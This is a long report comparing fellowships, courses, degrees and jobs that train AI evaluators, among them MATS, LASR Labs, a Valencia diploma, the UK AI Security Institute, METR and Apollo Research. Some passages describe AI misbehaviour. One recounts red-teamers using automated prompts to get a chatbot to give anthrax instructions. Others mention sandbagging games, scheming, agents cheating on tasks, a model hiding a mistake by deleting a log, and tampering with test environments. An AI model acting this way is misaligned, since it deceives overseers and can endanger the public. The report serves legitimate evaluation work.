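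A good application also doesn't predict much about how a fellow will do. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* looked at three earlier cohorts, using data on 55 to 67 fellows from each, and found that application data accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them afterwards. These comparisons cover only admitted fellows, who differ less than applicants do, and a rating also depends on the project and on how well mentor and fellow get on. Even so, they give little reason to think that MATS can identify the best evaluators in advance.

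Developers' staff helped select trainees as well as teach them, since some applicants to the megastream took a test that Anthropic had designed. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found almost no correlation between test scores and results among the 87 people who had both. For winter 2027, MATS gives all applicants a 20-minute reasoning test, and those who advance on the empirical track face further assessments of research taste and coding. The final match takes both sides' rankings into account.

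### LASR Labs, one team and one paper

LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) shares ARENA's building, the London Initiative for Safe AI. Its summer 2026 programme runs full time and in person for 13 weeks, from 20 July to 16 October. It pays participants £11,000 towards living costs and provides food, office space and travel. The stipend rises to £15,000 for the cohort that starts in January 2027. Unlike MATS, LASR doesn't offer housing, and London rent takes up a good part of the stipend.

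Applicants complete a skills assessment and an interview. LASR looks for machine-learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills, but it doesn't require a particular career. Past participants include undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety.

In the first week, participants study and criticise several possible projects. They say which they prefer, and LASR puts them into teams of three or four, each with a supervisor. Each team has the remaining 12 weeks to write one research paper and submit it to a conference or workshop, or post it as a preprint. Half of the papers from the spring 2025 cohort were accepted at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Acceptance shows that the reviewers found the research sound and new, but it is weak evidence that a regulator could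 use it.

Projects have covered AI control and alignment as well as evaluation, so a participant may end up on a team that does no evaluation work. Recent topics include evaluation awareness, which is models' ability to recognise when they are being tested. The supervisors include Magda Dubois, from UK AISI's team on the science of evaluations, and Felix Hofstätter of Apollo Research.

### What the two formats teach an evaluator

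A MATS fellow usually has her own project, sometimes with collaborators. If she builds an evaluation, she does every part of the work, including the parts she is bad at, and has to defend the result to a mentor who may build evaluations professionally. Her mistakes are also more likely to go unnoticed, because a mentor who supervises her for an hour a week can't read many transcripts.

A LASR team can divide this work much as a professional evaluation team would. One participant might build the agent's environment while another checks the scoring and a third handles the statistics. They can also mark the same answers separately and see where they disagree, which is hard to do alone. However, a participant who spends 12 weeks writing software may leave without having designed a test.

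LASR and MATS also differ in what trainees produce. Every LASR team writes an academic paper, so participants learn to explain their methods to sceptical outside readers. MATS fellows may write papers too, but MATS also accepts evaluation suites, software and technical reports, which are closer to what a safety institute or third-party tester uses. An official deciding on a release may need a careful repeat of an old test on a new model, which few conferences would publish because papers have to offer something new.

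MATS is probably better for larger evaluations because it offers an extension. Three months is enough to build a benchmark and run it on several models, but recruiting experts for a human baseline, or rebuilding tasks after the first results reveal flaws, can easily take longer. LASR's fixed end date gives trainees better practice at working to a deadline. Neither programme guarantees that trainees will test an unreleased model in the weeks before its launch.

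Both formats are meant for trainees who already have many of the basic skills. The Lila stream is aimed at fellows who have built or run evaluations of language models, or have applied AI to a science, and who can test hypotheses and modify agent software such as Inspect. ARENA's evaluations week would help more with the software than with the statistics. For a newcomer like Ana, a short course followed by a fellowship makes more sense than either alone.

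### What alumni say they gained

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, from the same unofficial set of analyses, uses 106 of those replies to count how often respondents credited each factor for the programme's effect on them.

| Benefit | Respondents who named it |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
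| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

In the table, skill comes first and contacts third, but the written summary below it says that contacts and a stronger CV "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often. The summary would be right if it referred to the combined total for contacts, CVs and references, which is 75 mentions against 32 for skill. That total may count the same person more than once, though, and the summary doesn't say that it combines the categories. A later overview in the same set, *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, repeats the claim that alumni credit contacts and CVs and not skill, without the figures needed to check it.

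Alumni with good jobs and fond memories were probably more likely to reply, yet fewer than a third of respondents named better skills as a benefit. The rest may still have learned something, since the 126 answers suggest that many respondents named only one benefit or none. A CV entry and a reference from a well-known researcher can get someone hired without making her a better evaluator. Those might be the most useful things a fellowship offers Ana, whose experience is in banking, because an employer can already see that she knows security but needs evidence that she can do research on AI.

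## The Valencia diploma and university teaching on AI evaluation

The International Programme on AI Evaluation, which its organisers call the first academic programme on the subject, ran from February to May 2026, mostly online, and ended with a week in Valencia. The organisers hope that a university-style qualification will mean more to officials than a reference from a researcher who is well known in AI but unknown to them. The diploma is awarded by ValgrAI, a non-profit foundation of the regional government, companies and the region's five public universities. José Hernández-Orallo, who holds posts at Cambridge and the Universitat Politècnica de València (UPV), runs the programme.

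The 150 scheduled hours included 90 of online lectures, activities and networking, 20 of practical courses and 40 in the final week, according to ValgrAI's *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation*. Coefficient Giving paid for full scholarships for all 40 places. Graduates receive 15 European credits, a quarter of the credits in a one-year master's degree. A credit normally represents 25 to 30 hours of work, including independent study, so 15 credits should take 375 to 450 hours. The organisers told applicants to expect about 20 hours a week, which comes to closer to 300 hours in total. Either figure is several times the length of ARENA's one week on evaluations.

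### Ten modules and a range of methods

The organisers' announcement, *International Programme on AI Evaluation*, lists ten modules. Two introduce evaluation and the architecture of AI systems. Five cover ways of evaluating a model: benchmarks and competitions, red-teaming, construct-based evaluation, mechanistic interpretability, and alignment and control evaluations. The other three are on metrics and experimental methods, governance and regulation, and AI's effects on society. Each module includes a mini project with common tools such as Inspect and Hugging Face.

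The organisers argue that people often confuse these methods, partly because "evaluation" can mean either benchmarking or red-teaming, and so don't know how to combine them. For the model that might help a novice attack critical infrastructure, a benchmark gives the success rate on a fixed set of mock networks. Red-teamers, who attack the model as a hostile user would, may find a prompt that gets past its refusals, but one such prompt doesn't show how often the resulting attack would work. Construct-based evaluation checks whether the benchmark score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure, here moving between machines, or something else, such as familiarity with one type of network. An evaluator who knows only one of these methods could easily give the official an incomplete answer.

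Construct-based evaluation draws on psychometrics, the science of testing people, and is probably the programme's most useful addition to what ARENA teaches. Hernández-Orallo's newsletter, the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, describes a preprint on personality questionnaires for frontier models. The preprint attributes 81–90% of the models' apparent personalities to response bias, compared with 9–16% in humans. A model with this kind of bias might, for example, agree with most statements regardless of their content. A trainee could write several hundred agree-or-disagree statements about power-seeking, run them in Inspect without error and still measure little except this bias. Adding a reversed version of each statement would help expose the problem, because a model that agrees with both versions has not revealed a preference.

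Dangerous capabilities get less attention. The plan was to cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in small workshops during the Valencia week. None of the ten modules is specifically about human baselines or agent containment. Graduates will therefore probably be better at judging other people's tests than at building a realistic mock network. That may suit many of them, since the programme is also meant for people who make decisions about AI and may never run an evaluation.

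### Teachers, projects and the first cohort

ValgrAI said teachers would come from nine organisations besides the universities: the EU AI Office, UK AISI, FAR AI, RAND, Epoch AI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research, Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind is the only clear frontier developer among them. Microsoft is a borderline case, since it agreed in May 2026 to let the British and American governments test frontier models of its own. An advertisement for the programme, copied in PitchMeAI's *Want to get hired at International Programme on AI Evaluation*, also listed OpenAI as a source of teachers, but ValgrAI's list doesn't include it.

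Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind gave one of the first two public seminars, on evaluating multi-agent systems. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich gave the other, on estimating uncertainty. So trainees had more contact with developers' staff than participants in ARENA's evaluations week did, but much less than MATS fellows whose mentors work for a developer.

For the capstone project, small teams designed and carried out an original evaluation under a mentor. They were due to start before the week in Valencia and present their progress there. In *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation*, Mason-Williams (2026) describes the research he presented on how models' behavioural tendencies affect their performance on reasoning tasks. The research came from AgentGuard, a project that Hernández-Orallo runs with Microsoft Research Asia.

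Tendencies need different treatment from abilities because more ability should always help with a task, whereas an agent can fail because it is too cautious to run any commands or too rash to check what a command will delete. Some of the newsletter's contributors helped write a preprint on measuring such tendencies. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest*, adding these measurements to those of ability improved predictions of whether a model would succeed, though only incrementally. Mason-Williams reports that differences in tendencies can lead to differences in performance, but he doesn't name the models or give the size of the effect, so his account is better evidence of what participants worked on than of the quality of their work.

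He also says that more than 600 people applied, about 15 for each place, so the programme was roughly as competitive as ARENA and MATS. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* described the group in its capstone week as a "30+ cohort". Up to ten of the 40 may have dropped out or missed that week, or the newsletter's figure may be imprecise.

There is no public record of where the first cohort went next. Mason-Williams was still a doctoral student in September 2026. ValgrAI wants its graduates to join "top research labs, government agencies, and industry", so it would presumably consider it a success if a developer hired one.

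There is also no public sign that the planned master's degree has opened. The organisers originally intended to turn the pilot into a full master's in the next academic year. On its site, ValgrAI describes the pilot as a foundation for the first such degree and invites people to join the next cohort. In July 2026, Hernández-Orallo's page still listed the existing programme and didn't mention a master's.

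### What the credential is worth

The organisers accept that people can do great work without an academic background, but they think credentials may help evaluators to inform decision-makers. The argument has some force, because a minister who can't tell a good evaluation from a bad one needs another way to choose between evaluators who disagree, and a recognised qualification is easier to check than a research record.

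But European officials have recently chosen experts without asking for a degree. In June 2026 the European AI Office was planning a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Its *Call for participants* (2026) asked for experience of high-quality evaluations, a strong record of writing on evaluation policy, or both. Members of the office's network of evaluators, who had joined through earlier workshops, had only to state their membership and show that they worked on the topic. These criteria were for advising on the rules, and those for doing evaluations could be stricter. Even so, the call suggests that the office is used to judging people in this field by their work.

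Job advertisements are still a weak test of the Valencia diploma itself. The first students finished it in May 2026, so few employers will have met a graduate, and an advertisement that asked for the diploma by name would exclude almost everyone.

The diploma could become more valuable if the AI Office decides that evaluators need formal qualifications. The office supplied some of the programme's teachers, and the EU has selected Hernández-Orallo for its 60-member scientific panel on AI, which advises on evaluation methods, according to UPV's *European AI Law* (2026). For now, Ana, the bank security tester, would probably gain more from publishing her capstone study than from the 15 credits, because a recruiter in London may not have heard of ValgrAI but can read the study.

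### Two measurement courses at Stanford

Stanford's teaching on evaluation is more mathematical. Its *CS 321M* (2026), a graduate course in "AI measurement science", ran in spring 2026. Students attend weekly lectures and lead discussions of papers. They take three quizzes, complete two homework assignments on implementing and analysing measurement methods, and develop a new method or analysis for a final project. The course counts towards a breadth requirement for doctoral students in computer science.

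One of its subjects is item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question on the same scale. In the Rasch model, the simplest version,

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. Suppose model A correctly answers 70% of a set of questions that all have difficulty −0.5, and model B correctly answers 60% of a set that all have difficulty 0.5. The formula puts A's ability at −0.5 + ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.35, and B's at 0.5 + ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.91, so B has the higher ability despite its lower score. On questions of difficulty 0, A would be right about 59% of the time and B about 71%.

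To put both sets of questions on one scale, the evaluator needs some models that have answered questions from both, and she has to assume that a single kind of ability explains success on all the questions. That assumption fails if A has memorised some answers, or if it is good at programming and bad at biology. Stanford's *CS321M materials library* lists interpreting such assumptions and failures as one of the course's learning outcomes.

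Government evaluators already use the theory. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's testing centre, used it to combine results from several benchmarks and estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported but did worse on a set CAISI had held back.

In the same term, Zrnic taught another Stanford course on making AI systems reliable and scientifically sound (Zrnic 2026). It has two 80-minute classes a week and problem sets that combine mathematics with coding. The first four lectures cover benchmarks and held-out test data, estimating error by reusing data, the bias from selecting the best model, and "adaptive overfitting".

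Adaptive overfitting can happen during elicitation, when an evaluator keeps changing the set-up in response to results on the same questions. Suppose she tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 50% with every prompt. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the best of the 20 will average about 59%, and the evaluator may mistake a lucky prompt for a better one. On fresh questions, the same prompt would average about 50%, which is why the International Network recommends keeping some tasks unseen until the final run.

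Both courses are about measurement in general, so students would still have to learn elsewhere how attackers or biologists work. But they teach the statistics that some ARENA participants felt they lacked. Students can also practise most of the methods on saved answers from existing models, without special access.

Access matters more for original research. Vals, a company that builds evaluations for fields such as law and finance, says doctoral students and academics usually lack access to frontier models, enough money to query them and the engineering needed for large experiments. Vals was advertising a fellowship that offers help with these problems, so it has a reason to emphasise them. A preprint covered in the May newsletter argues that the models in published evaluations are falling further behind the best ones available. The newsletter's contributors were sceptical because the widening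 gap could be an artefact of the preprint's scale for measuring ability.

### What a doctorate adds

A doctoral student has several years to find out why an evaluation method fails, while a student on a five-week course barely has time to get it running. Arduin Findeis, a doctoral candidate at the University of Cambridge, has given a talk on the persistent problems he has met in seven years of evaluating AI systems and why most attempts to solve them have failed. He could recognise a flawed proposal because he had seen something similar fail, and that experience is hard to teach in a lecture.

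Doctoral students also have to produce something new and defend it to specialists. The Stanford group behind CS321M will hold its first workshop on AI measurement science on 9 October 2026. Every submitted paper will get at least three reviews from people who don't know who wrote it.

Shorter degrees can produce original methods too. One master's thesis proposed replacing pass@k, which measures whether a model succeeds at least once in *k* attempts, with a Bayesian method that gives a range of plausible success rates. This matters for safety because a model that fails all five attempts at a task has a pass@5 of zero, yet an attacker who can retry many times might still succeed. If an evaluator starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, she can conclude from those five failures only that the true rate is below 39%, with 95% probability.

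The main drawback of a doctorate is how long it takes. UK AISI estimated in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own was doubling about every 4.7 months. If that continued through a three-year doctorate, the tasks would become about 200 times as long. A benchmark that a student built in the first year would probably be far too easy by the last. Research on how to detect memorised answers or combine results from different tests should stay useful for longer, so a thesis on methods would be a better choice for a future evaluator.

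Doctoral students can also take short courses. Mason-Williams spent three months of 2025 on a fellowship in European AI policy, as he describes in *Israel Mason-Williams*, and joined the Valencia programme in 2026. He already knew how to do research, and says the programme helped him ask whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to.

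## The UK AI Security Institute as a place to train

Students can practise most evaluation methods on public models, but few test a model before its release. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute do this regularly. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and recruits from universities and fellowships as well as from developers. Recruits learn on the job, so what they learn depends on which team they join and who else is on it.

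### Growth since 2023

The AI Security Institute began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. According to its progress reports, it took on 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024 and had more than 30 by May 2024. In June 2026, its *About* page reported more than 100 technical staff.

If both minimums are close to the true numbers, the technical staff grew by about 70 in 25 months, a net gain of roughly 34 a year. The gain in evaluators was smaller, because the technical staff also include people who research safeguards or maintain software. By comparison, MATS planned to take 120 fellows in the summer of 2026 alone.

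The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a lower figure of roughly 100 employees in total in May 2026. The institute also employs policy, operations and strategy staff, so the newspaper either counted only technical staff or gave too low a figure.

The institute has a budget of £66 million a year. It received £240 million from the government in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. At £66 million a year, that would last between three and four years. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the government promised another £120 million in October 2026.

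### The teams that test models

Each team needs different skills. The Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks or act without human control, and another team covers chemical and biological weapons. The Red Team attacks the safeguards meant to stop models from helping with cyberattacks or weapons. The Human Influence team studies how models change people's attitudes and behaviour, and the Model Transparency team examines whether evaluations can be trusted when a model may detect that it is being tested.

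The New York Times describes four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused when they asked for the ingredients in various ways. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave detailed instructions. The Red Team passes results like this to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. A trainee outside the institute can attack a public model in much the same way, but she may never hear whether the developer fixed the problem, or get to attack the new version before its release.

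The Model Transparency team has run "auditing games" on sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does badly in a test. One group gives some models a hidden behaviour, and another group tries to work out which models have it and can then check its conclusions against the right answer. Evaluators of real models rarely get such clear feedback, so these games are probably good practice for newcomers as well as useful research.

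The same team works with records of models' reasoning from several developers and may review a developer's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Both kinds of work are hard to practise elsewhere. A developer's own evaluator might see more of that company's systems but would probably not see competitors' unreleased models.

The Human Influence team runs randomised controlled trials, which randomly assign participants to talk to different versions of an AI system or to none. It published a study of AI persuasion in *Science*. A newcomer to the team can learn to recruit participants and design experiments on people, which ARENA's evaluations week doesn't cover.

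### How a recruit learns the work

The AI Security Institute publishes little about how it trains its staff. Its *Careers* page lists five days off for learning and development, an annual stipend for the same purpose, and money for conferences and outside collaborations. The time off would be enough for a short course every year, such as ARENA's five-day evaluations week, but not for a fellowship.

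Neither the page nor the institute's 2026 advertisements for research posts describe an induction course, a residency or a system that pairs each recruit with a senior colleague. The institute may well do some of these things anyway. Most employers give new staff some kind of induction, and the institute has more reason than most because it handles unreleased models and sensitive information about weapons. But there isn't enough public evidence to conclude that it has a formal training scheme.

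The evidence of informal teaching is stronger. In a 2025 job advertisement, the AI Security Institute said it would interview candidates partly on their ability to learn through coaching. For a 2026 post on its misuse red team, it said strong candidates might also have experience of improving a team through mentoring and feedback. The institute therefore seems to expect senior staff to teach and junior staff to learn from them, although this presumably happens more often in some teams than in others.

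Six members of the institute's Red Team also supervise outside fellows in London through MATS. MATS's *UKAISI Red-Team* page promises weekly meetings. The mentors offer project directions and help define the project, then the fellow decides how to approach it. This arrangement is better documented than anything the institute does for its own recruits. It may help the institute recruit, because a mentor can learn much more about a fellow in three months of supervision than an interviewer can in an hour.

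People can also learn the job on secondment, working for one organisation while remaining employed by another. The institute's 2026 advertisements mention secondees, but only to say that their benefits may differ. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 that allowed for transfers of experts. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announced in May 2026 that the British and Australian institutes had agreed to work together, and that similar transfers were possible. Neither agreement is evidence that anyone has gone on an exchange. Australia's institute opened only this year, so its staff might gain more from an exchange than their British colleagues would.

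The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 the following month. In July 2025 the British institute reported on an international exercise in testing agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. When two teams test the same model and get different results, they have to find out whether the cause is the prompts, the tools or the scoring. A newcomer can learn a good deal from taking part in this, though the institute presents these exercises as research, not training.

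All this depends on access that developers give voluntarily. In September 2026 the institute said in a published letter that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the institute was testing the latest models again in October, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If the institute lost access for longer, its staff could still do research on public models, but recruits would lose the experience that is hardest to get elsewhere.

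### Entry requirements, pay and contracts

The clearest opening for a junior researcher in 2026 was on the Human Influence team. The AI Security Institute described the post as especially suited to recent master's graduates or early-stage doctoral students, and said hires would design and run studies with its research scientists. The table compares the post with two other research posts from that year.

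| Team | Deadline | Level of post | Annual pay | Contract length given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Influence | 1 June | Level 3, the lowest advertised | £65,000–£75,000 | 6 months |
| Model Transparency | 7 June | Level 4, or Level 5 for exceptional candidates | £85,000–£115,000 | None |
| Misuse Red Team | 30 September | Junior to principal | £65,000–£145,000 | None |

Even the Human Influence post required a degree, knowledge of how developers train and evaluate frontier models, and experience of planning and running experiments on people. The institute encouraged people who didn't meet every criterion to apply, so it may have been flexible about some of these.

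The red-team post was open to juniors too, but the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advertisement suggests that "junior" means someone early in a research career. Its examples of suitable experience include hands-on research with language models and peer-reviewed papers at leading machine-learning conferences. These aren't requirements, but a programmer who had just finished ARENA would be competing with people who had already published.

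For Model Transparency, the institute required relevant, high-quality public work, such as papers or blog posts. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement also lists MATS or similar training as a useful but optional sign of a good research scientist. A fellowship project can meet the requirement for public work. Someone like Ana may have years of experience in bank security that she can't publish because her clients' weaknesses are confidential. Her three-month fellowship project could therefore count for more with the institute than its length suggests.

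Applicants for technical posts submit a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and have two to four interviews. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these posts and sponsor their visas. Security vetting can be a greater obstacle for foreign researchers. Some of the more sensitive roles need a clearance that usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten.

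Pay consists of a civil service salary and a "technical talent allowance". At Level 3, a base salary of £39,850 comes with an allowance of between £25,150 and £35,150. At the top level, the allowance is nearly half of total pay. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension, or about £11,500 a year at Level 3.

The institute pays junior employees more than LASR Labs pays participants in its summer programme. The lowest Level 3 salary is about £5,400 a month before tax, while LASR's £11,000 stipend comes to about £3,700 a month. Senior staff, however, could earn far more elsewhere. Apart from its leaders, the institute's staff earn at most £145,000, and The New York Times reports that many of them turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Some described their time in government as a "tour of duty", which suggests they did not expect to stay for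 their whole careers.

A 2024 advertisement from the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, offered a temporary post, loan or secondment of 12 to 24 months. The Model Transparency and red-team advertisements from 2026 don't state a contract length, so it's unclear whether that is still the usual term. A recruit on a six-month contract could help run one or two studies but might leave before the team published them. Two years would be enough to work on several releases and learn from mistakes on the early ones.

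The AI Security Institute had few openings for juniors by autumn 2026. In October its job board had eight listings. Four invited expressions of interest in possible posts, including research director, and three others were for a senior software engineer and two team leads. In November the careers page showed no open technical roles. Hiring may pick up again when the new funding arrives.

Senior researchers' time is probably a bigger obstacle to taking on more juniors than money is. Twenty people at the top of Level 3 would cost about £1.7 million a year in pay and pensions, less than 3% of the institute's annual budget, though they would also need computing and office space. But they would take up a lot of time from senior researchers, who also test new models when a release is days away.

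### Where the institute's experts came from

Several of the institute's early leaders came from frontier developers. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before becoming the institute's chief technology officer in May 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The technical staff also include former Anthropic employees.

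Other staff learned their skills outside the developers. Joseph Bloom, who leads the Model Transparency team, is an alumnus of MATS. The biographies of the six Red Team mentors give a more detailed picture of one part of the institute:

| Mentor | Background given by MATS |
|---|---|
| Xander Davies | Computer science at Harvard, where he founded a student AI safety group; doctoral student at Oxford |
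| Robert Kirk | Doctorate at University College London (UCL) |
| Alexandra Souly | Mathematics at Cambridge and machine learning at UCL; internship at an academic AI safety centre; software engineer at Microsoft |
| Eric Winsor | Computer engineering degree at the University of Michigan |
| Giorgi Giglemiani | LASR Labs |
| Asa Cooper Stickland | Doctorate at Edinburgh; research post at New York University; MATS |

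None of the six biographies mentions a job at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and two mention a fellowship. Short biographies leave things out, and people who volunteer to mentor MATS fellows may be more likely than their colleagues to have done a fellowship themselves. Even so, the six include senior members of the team. Davies leads the Red Team, Kirk is acting head of its alignment work, and Winsor leads the misuse group with Davies. A recruit could learn most of the job from people who had never worked at any of those three companies.

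The leadership has changed too. In June 2026 the institute named Irving as an adviser to the Model Transparency team, but by November it listed him as its former chief scientist. Leung left her full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Henry de Zoete, a government adviser on AI and a technology entrepreneur, became director in August, as UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports. His chief strategy officer is Nate Burnikell, who previously led the institute's research and evaluation teams. Burnikell's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, shows that he came from the civil service, where he worked on Covid-19, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees. His career suggests that someone can learn to manage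 evaluators without having built AI models, though it doesn't show that they can learn the technical work that way.

These changes matter for training because informal teaching depends on particular people. A university course usually continues under someone else when its lecturer leaves, but a recruit who joined a team to learn from Irving had no guarantee that the teaching would continue if he left.

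### Learning from former developer staff

Suppose Ana joins the institute and spends two years under a manager who used to run evaluations at OpenAI. She passes the training test, but her manager may have brought a developer's habits of thought with him, and the test is meant to guard against those habits. If OpenAI tended to treat cyberattacks as more serious than manipulation, for example, he might do the same and teach Ana to do so.

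What Ana's manager passes on would be less harmful where she can check it herself. She can test whether a method for getting past a model's refusals works, whoever invented it, but it is harder to check his judgement about which threats to test for or how much evidence is enough to call a model safe. Former developer staff are therefore most likely to shape an evaluator's views at the start of an evaluation, when the team chooses the threat model, and at the end, when it decides what to tell officials.

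The institute's position should limit this influence. Its staff study models from competing companies and work with intelligence agencies and weapons experts, who bring their own ideas about what is dangerous. Ana's manager no longer depends on OpenAI for promotion. He may still own shares in the company, which would be a conflict of interest however good his teaching is. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining.

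The institute's results are some evidence that its staff do not simply defer to developers. The New York Times reports that they found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. This shows that a team drawn partly from developers can find weaknesses the developers missed. But most of the gaps were of a kind that developers also look for, so they can't show whether everyone is overlooking the same type of risk.

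On balance, it makes sense to count people like Ana as trained outside. A stricter rule that excluded anyone whose teacher had worked for a developer would also exclude many fellows and some ARENA participants, leaving too few evaluators for the category to be useful. It would be better to record separately where the teachers came from. A team whose members had all come from one company would then stand out, even if everyone who trained there counted as trained outside.

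### The American and European offices

The American counterpart is much smaller and has had more trouble keeping leaders. The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 it lost a new director within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By November the head of its parent institute was also acting as its director.

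The centre has also lost other staff and stopped publishing its research. This makes it a less promising place to train, whatever induction it offers, because newcomers need experienced colleagues to learn from and published work to show their next employer. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" but doesn't say how many staff it has, so its budget is the better basis for comparison.

The European AI Office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, whereas the British institute has no regulatory powers. Enforcement also needs lawyers and policy officials, so the Office's total staff would be a poor guide to how many evaluators it employs. The Office may affect training most through its workshop on evaluators' qualifications, because any resulting standard would influence what every other programme teaches.

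## METR and Apollo Research, where evaluators learn on the job

Third-party testers can also put newcomers to work on models that the public can't use yet. METR, a donation-funded non-profit in Berkeley, grew out of the evaluations team at another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Apollo Research works mainly from London, in the same building as ARENA and LASR Labs, and became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose) in 2026. It specialises in scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Neither organisation describes a formal apprenticeship in its job advertisements. Recruits seem to go more or less straight into real evaluations, so the advertisements are the best guide to what they learn, though employers write them to attract applicants.

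### A test campaign at Apollo Research

Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) advertises a job running "evaluation campaigns", which test models before their developers release them. In late 2025 Apollo ran a campaign about every two weeks, with thousands of runs across hundreds of test environments.

The engineer first runs all of Apollo's evaluations on the new model. She then goes through the transcripts with the help of a language model, looking for the most interesting evidence of what the new model can do and how it tends to behave. Where the new model has done something strange, she reads more closely and runs follow-up experiments. She sends the best evidence to the developer and answers its questions. She also automates parts of the process so that later campaigns go faster.

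A newcomer probably learns most from the follow-up experiments. Suppose Ana, the bank security tester, joins Apollo and finds a run in which the model deleted a log of its own actions. It may have been hiding a mistake or freeing up disk space. Ana could repeat the task with plenty of free space, and again with a log that records no mistake. If the model deletes the log only when the log records a mistake, it was more likely hiding the mistake. At one campaign a fortnight, she could investigate about 25 such cases a year, whereas a research fellow usually has one project.

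Ana's colleagues could check her conclusion, and so could the developer. According to Apollo Research's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Scientist/Engineer*, Alexander Meinke coordinates the evaluation team's research with guidance from the chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, while team members lead their own projects. The developer's staff know how they trained the model, so they may spot a misreading that nobody at Apollo could, but they also have a reason to prefer the harmless explanation. Ana would need an experienced colleague to help her judge when the developer is right and when to keep her own conclusion.

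Apollo Research has been more specific about a software engineer's first year. In *Evals Software Engineer* (2025), it expects the recruit to lead the design of tools for running evaluations, build checks that catch subtle changes in a model's behaviour, and help researchers debug their code. These demanding goals suit someone who can already write reliable software. The recruit would work closely with two full-time engineers already on the team. They would learn about evaluation mainly by helping the people who do it.

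METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* describes a similar job, in which the recruit connects new models to METR's agent software, runs them on tasks, checks the results and writes them up for developers, regulators and the public. METR wants people who can spot bugs in transcripts. This skill matters because agents have cheated in some of the runs that looked like successes on long tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

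METR's time-horizon tasks are almost too easy to measure what models can do, so it is building a second version. In 2026, it expected to start using this version over the following 6 to 18 months. Recruits who join during that period can also learn why the old tasks stopped being useful while they help design the new ones.

### What repeated access teaches

A single result is hard to interpret without others for comparison. Suppose a new model falsely claims to have finished a task in 8% of runs. If the last six models from three developers did so in 6–10% of runs, the new model is behaving much like the rest. If they did so in less than 1%, the developer should probably find out what changed before releasing the model. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) gives this as a main reason for Apollo's campaigns, which help Apollo distinguish patterns across many models from the quirks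 of one.

Apollo can make these comparisons because it works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Foresight Institute's *Marius Hobbhahn* lists four OpenAI models and three Anthropic models whose system cards include Apollo's evaluations. System cards are the reports that developers publish about their models.

Campaigns also expose newcomers to rare behaviour. Suppose a model tampers with its test environment in one of every 1,000 runs, and that the runs are independent. A trainee limited to 100 runs has about a 10% chance of getting at least one case, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095. In a campaign of 3,000 runs, the chance is about 95%. Someone still has to notice the tampering among 3,000 transcripts, and an automated scanner may miss a kind of behaviour that nobody has thought to describe.

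Trainees can practise some of this on public models. Anyone with a modest budget can run the same tests on models from several developers and compare the results. The main difference from testing an unreleased model is that other people have usually written about how public models behave, so trainees know what to look for. They also have no release date to meet, and nobody from the developer to tell them when they have misread a result.

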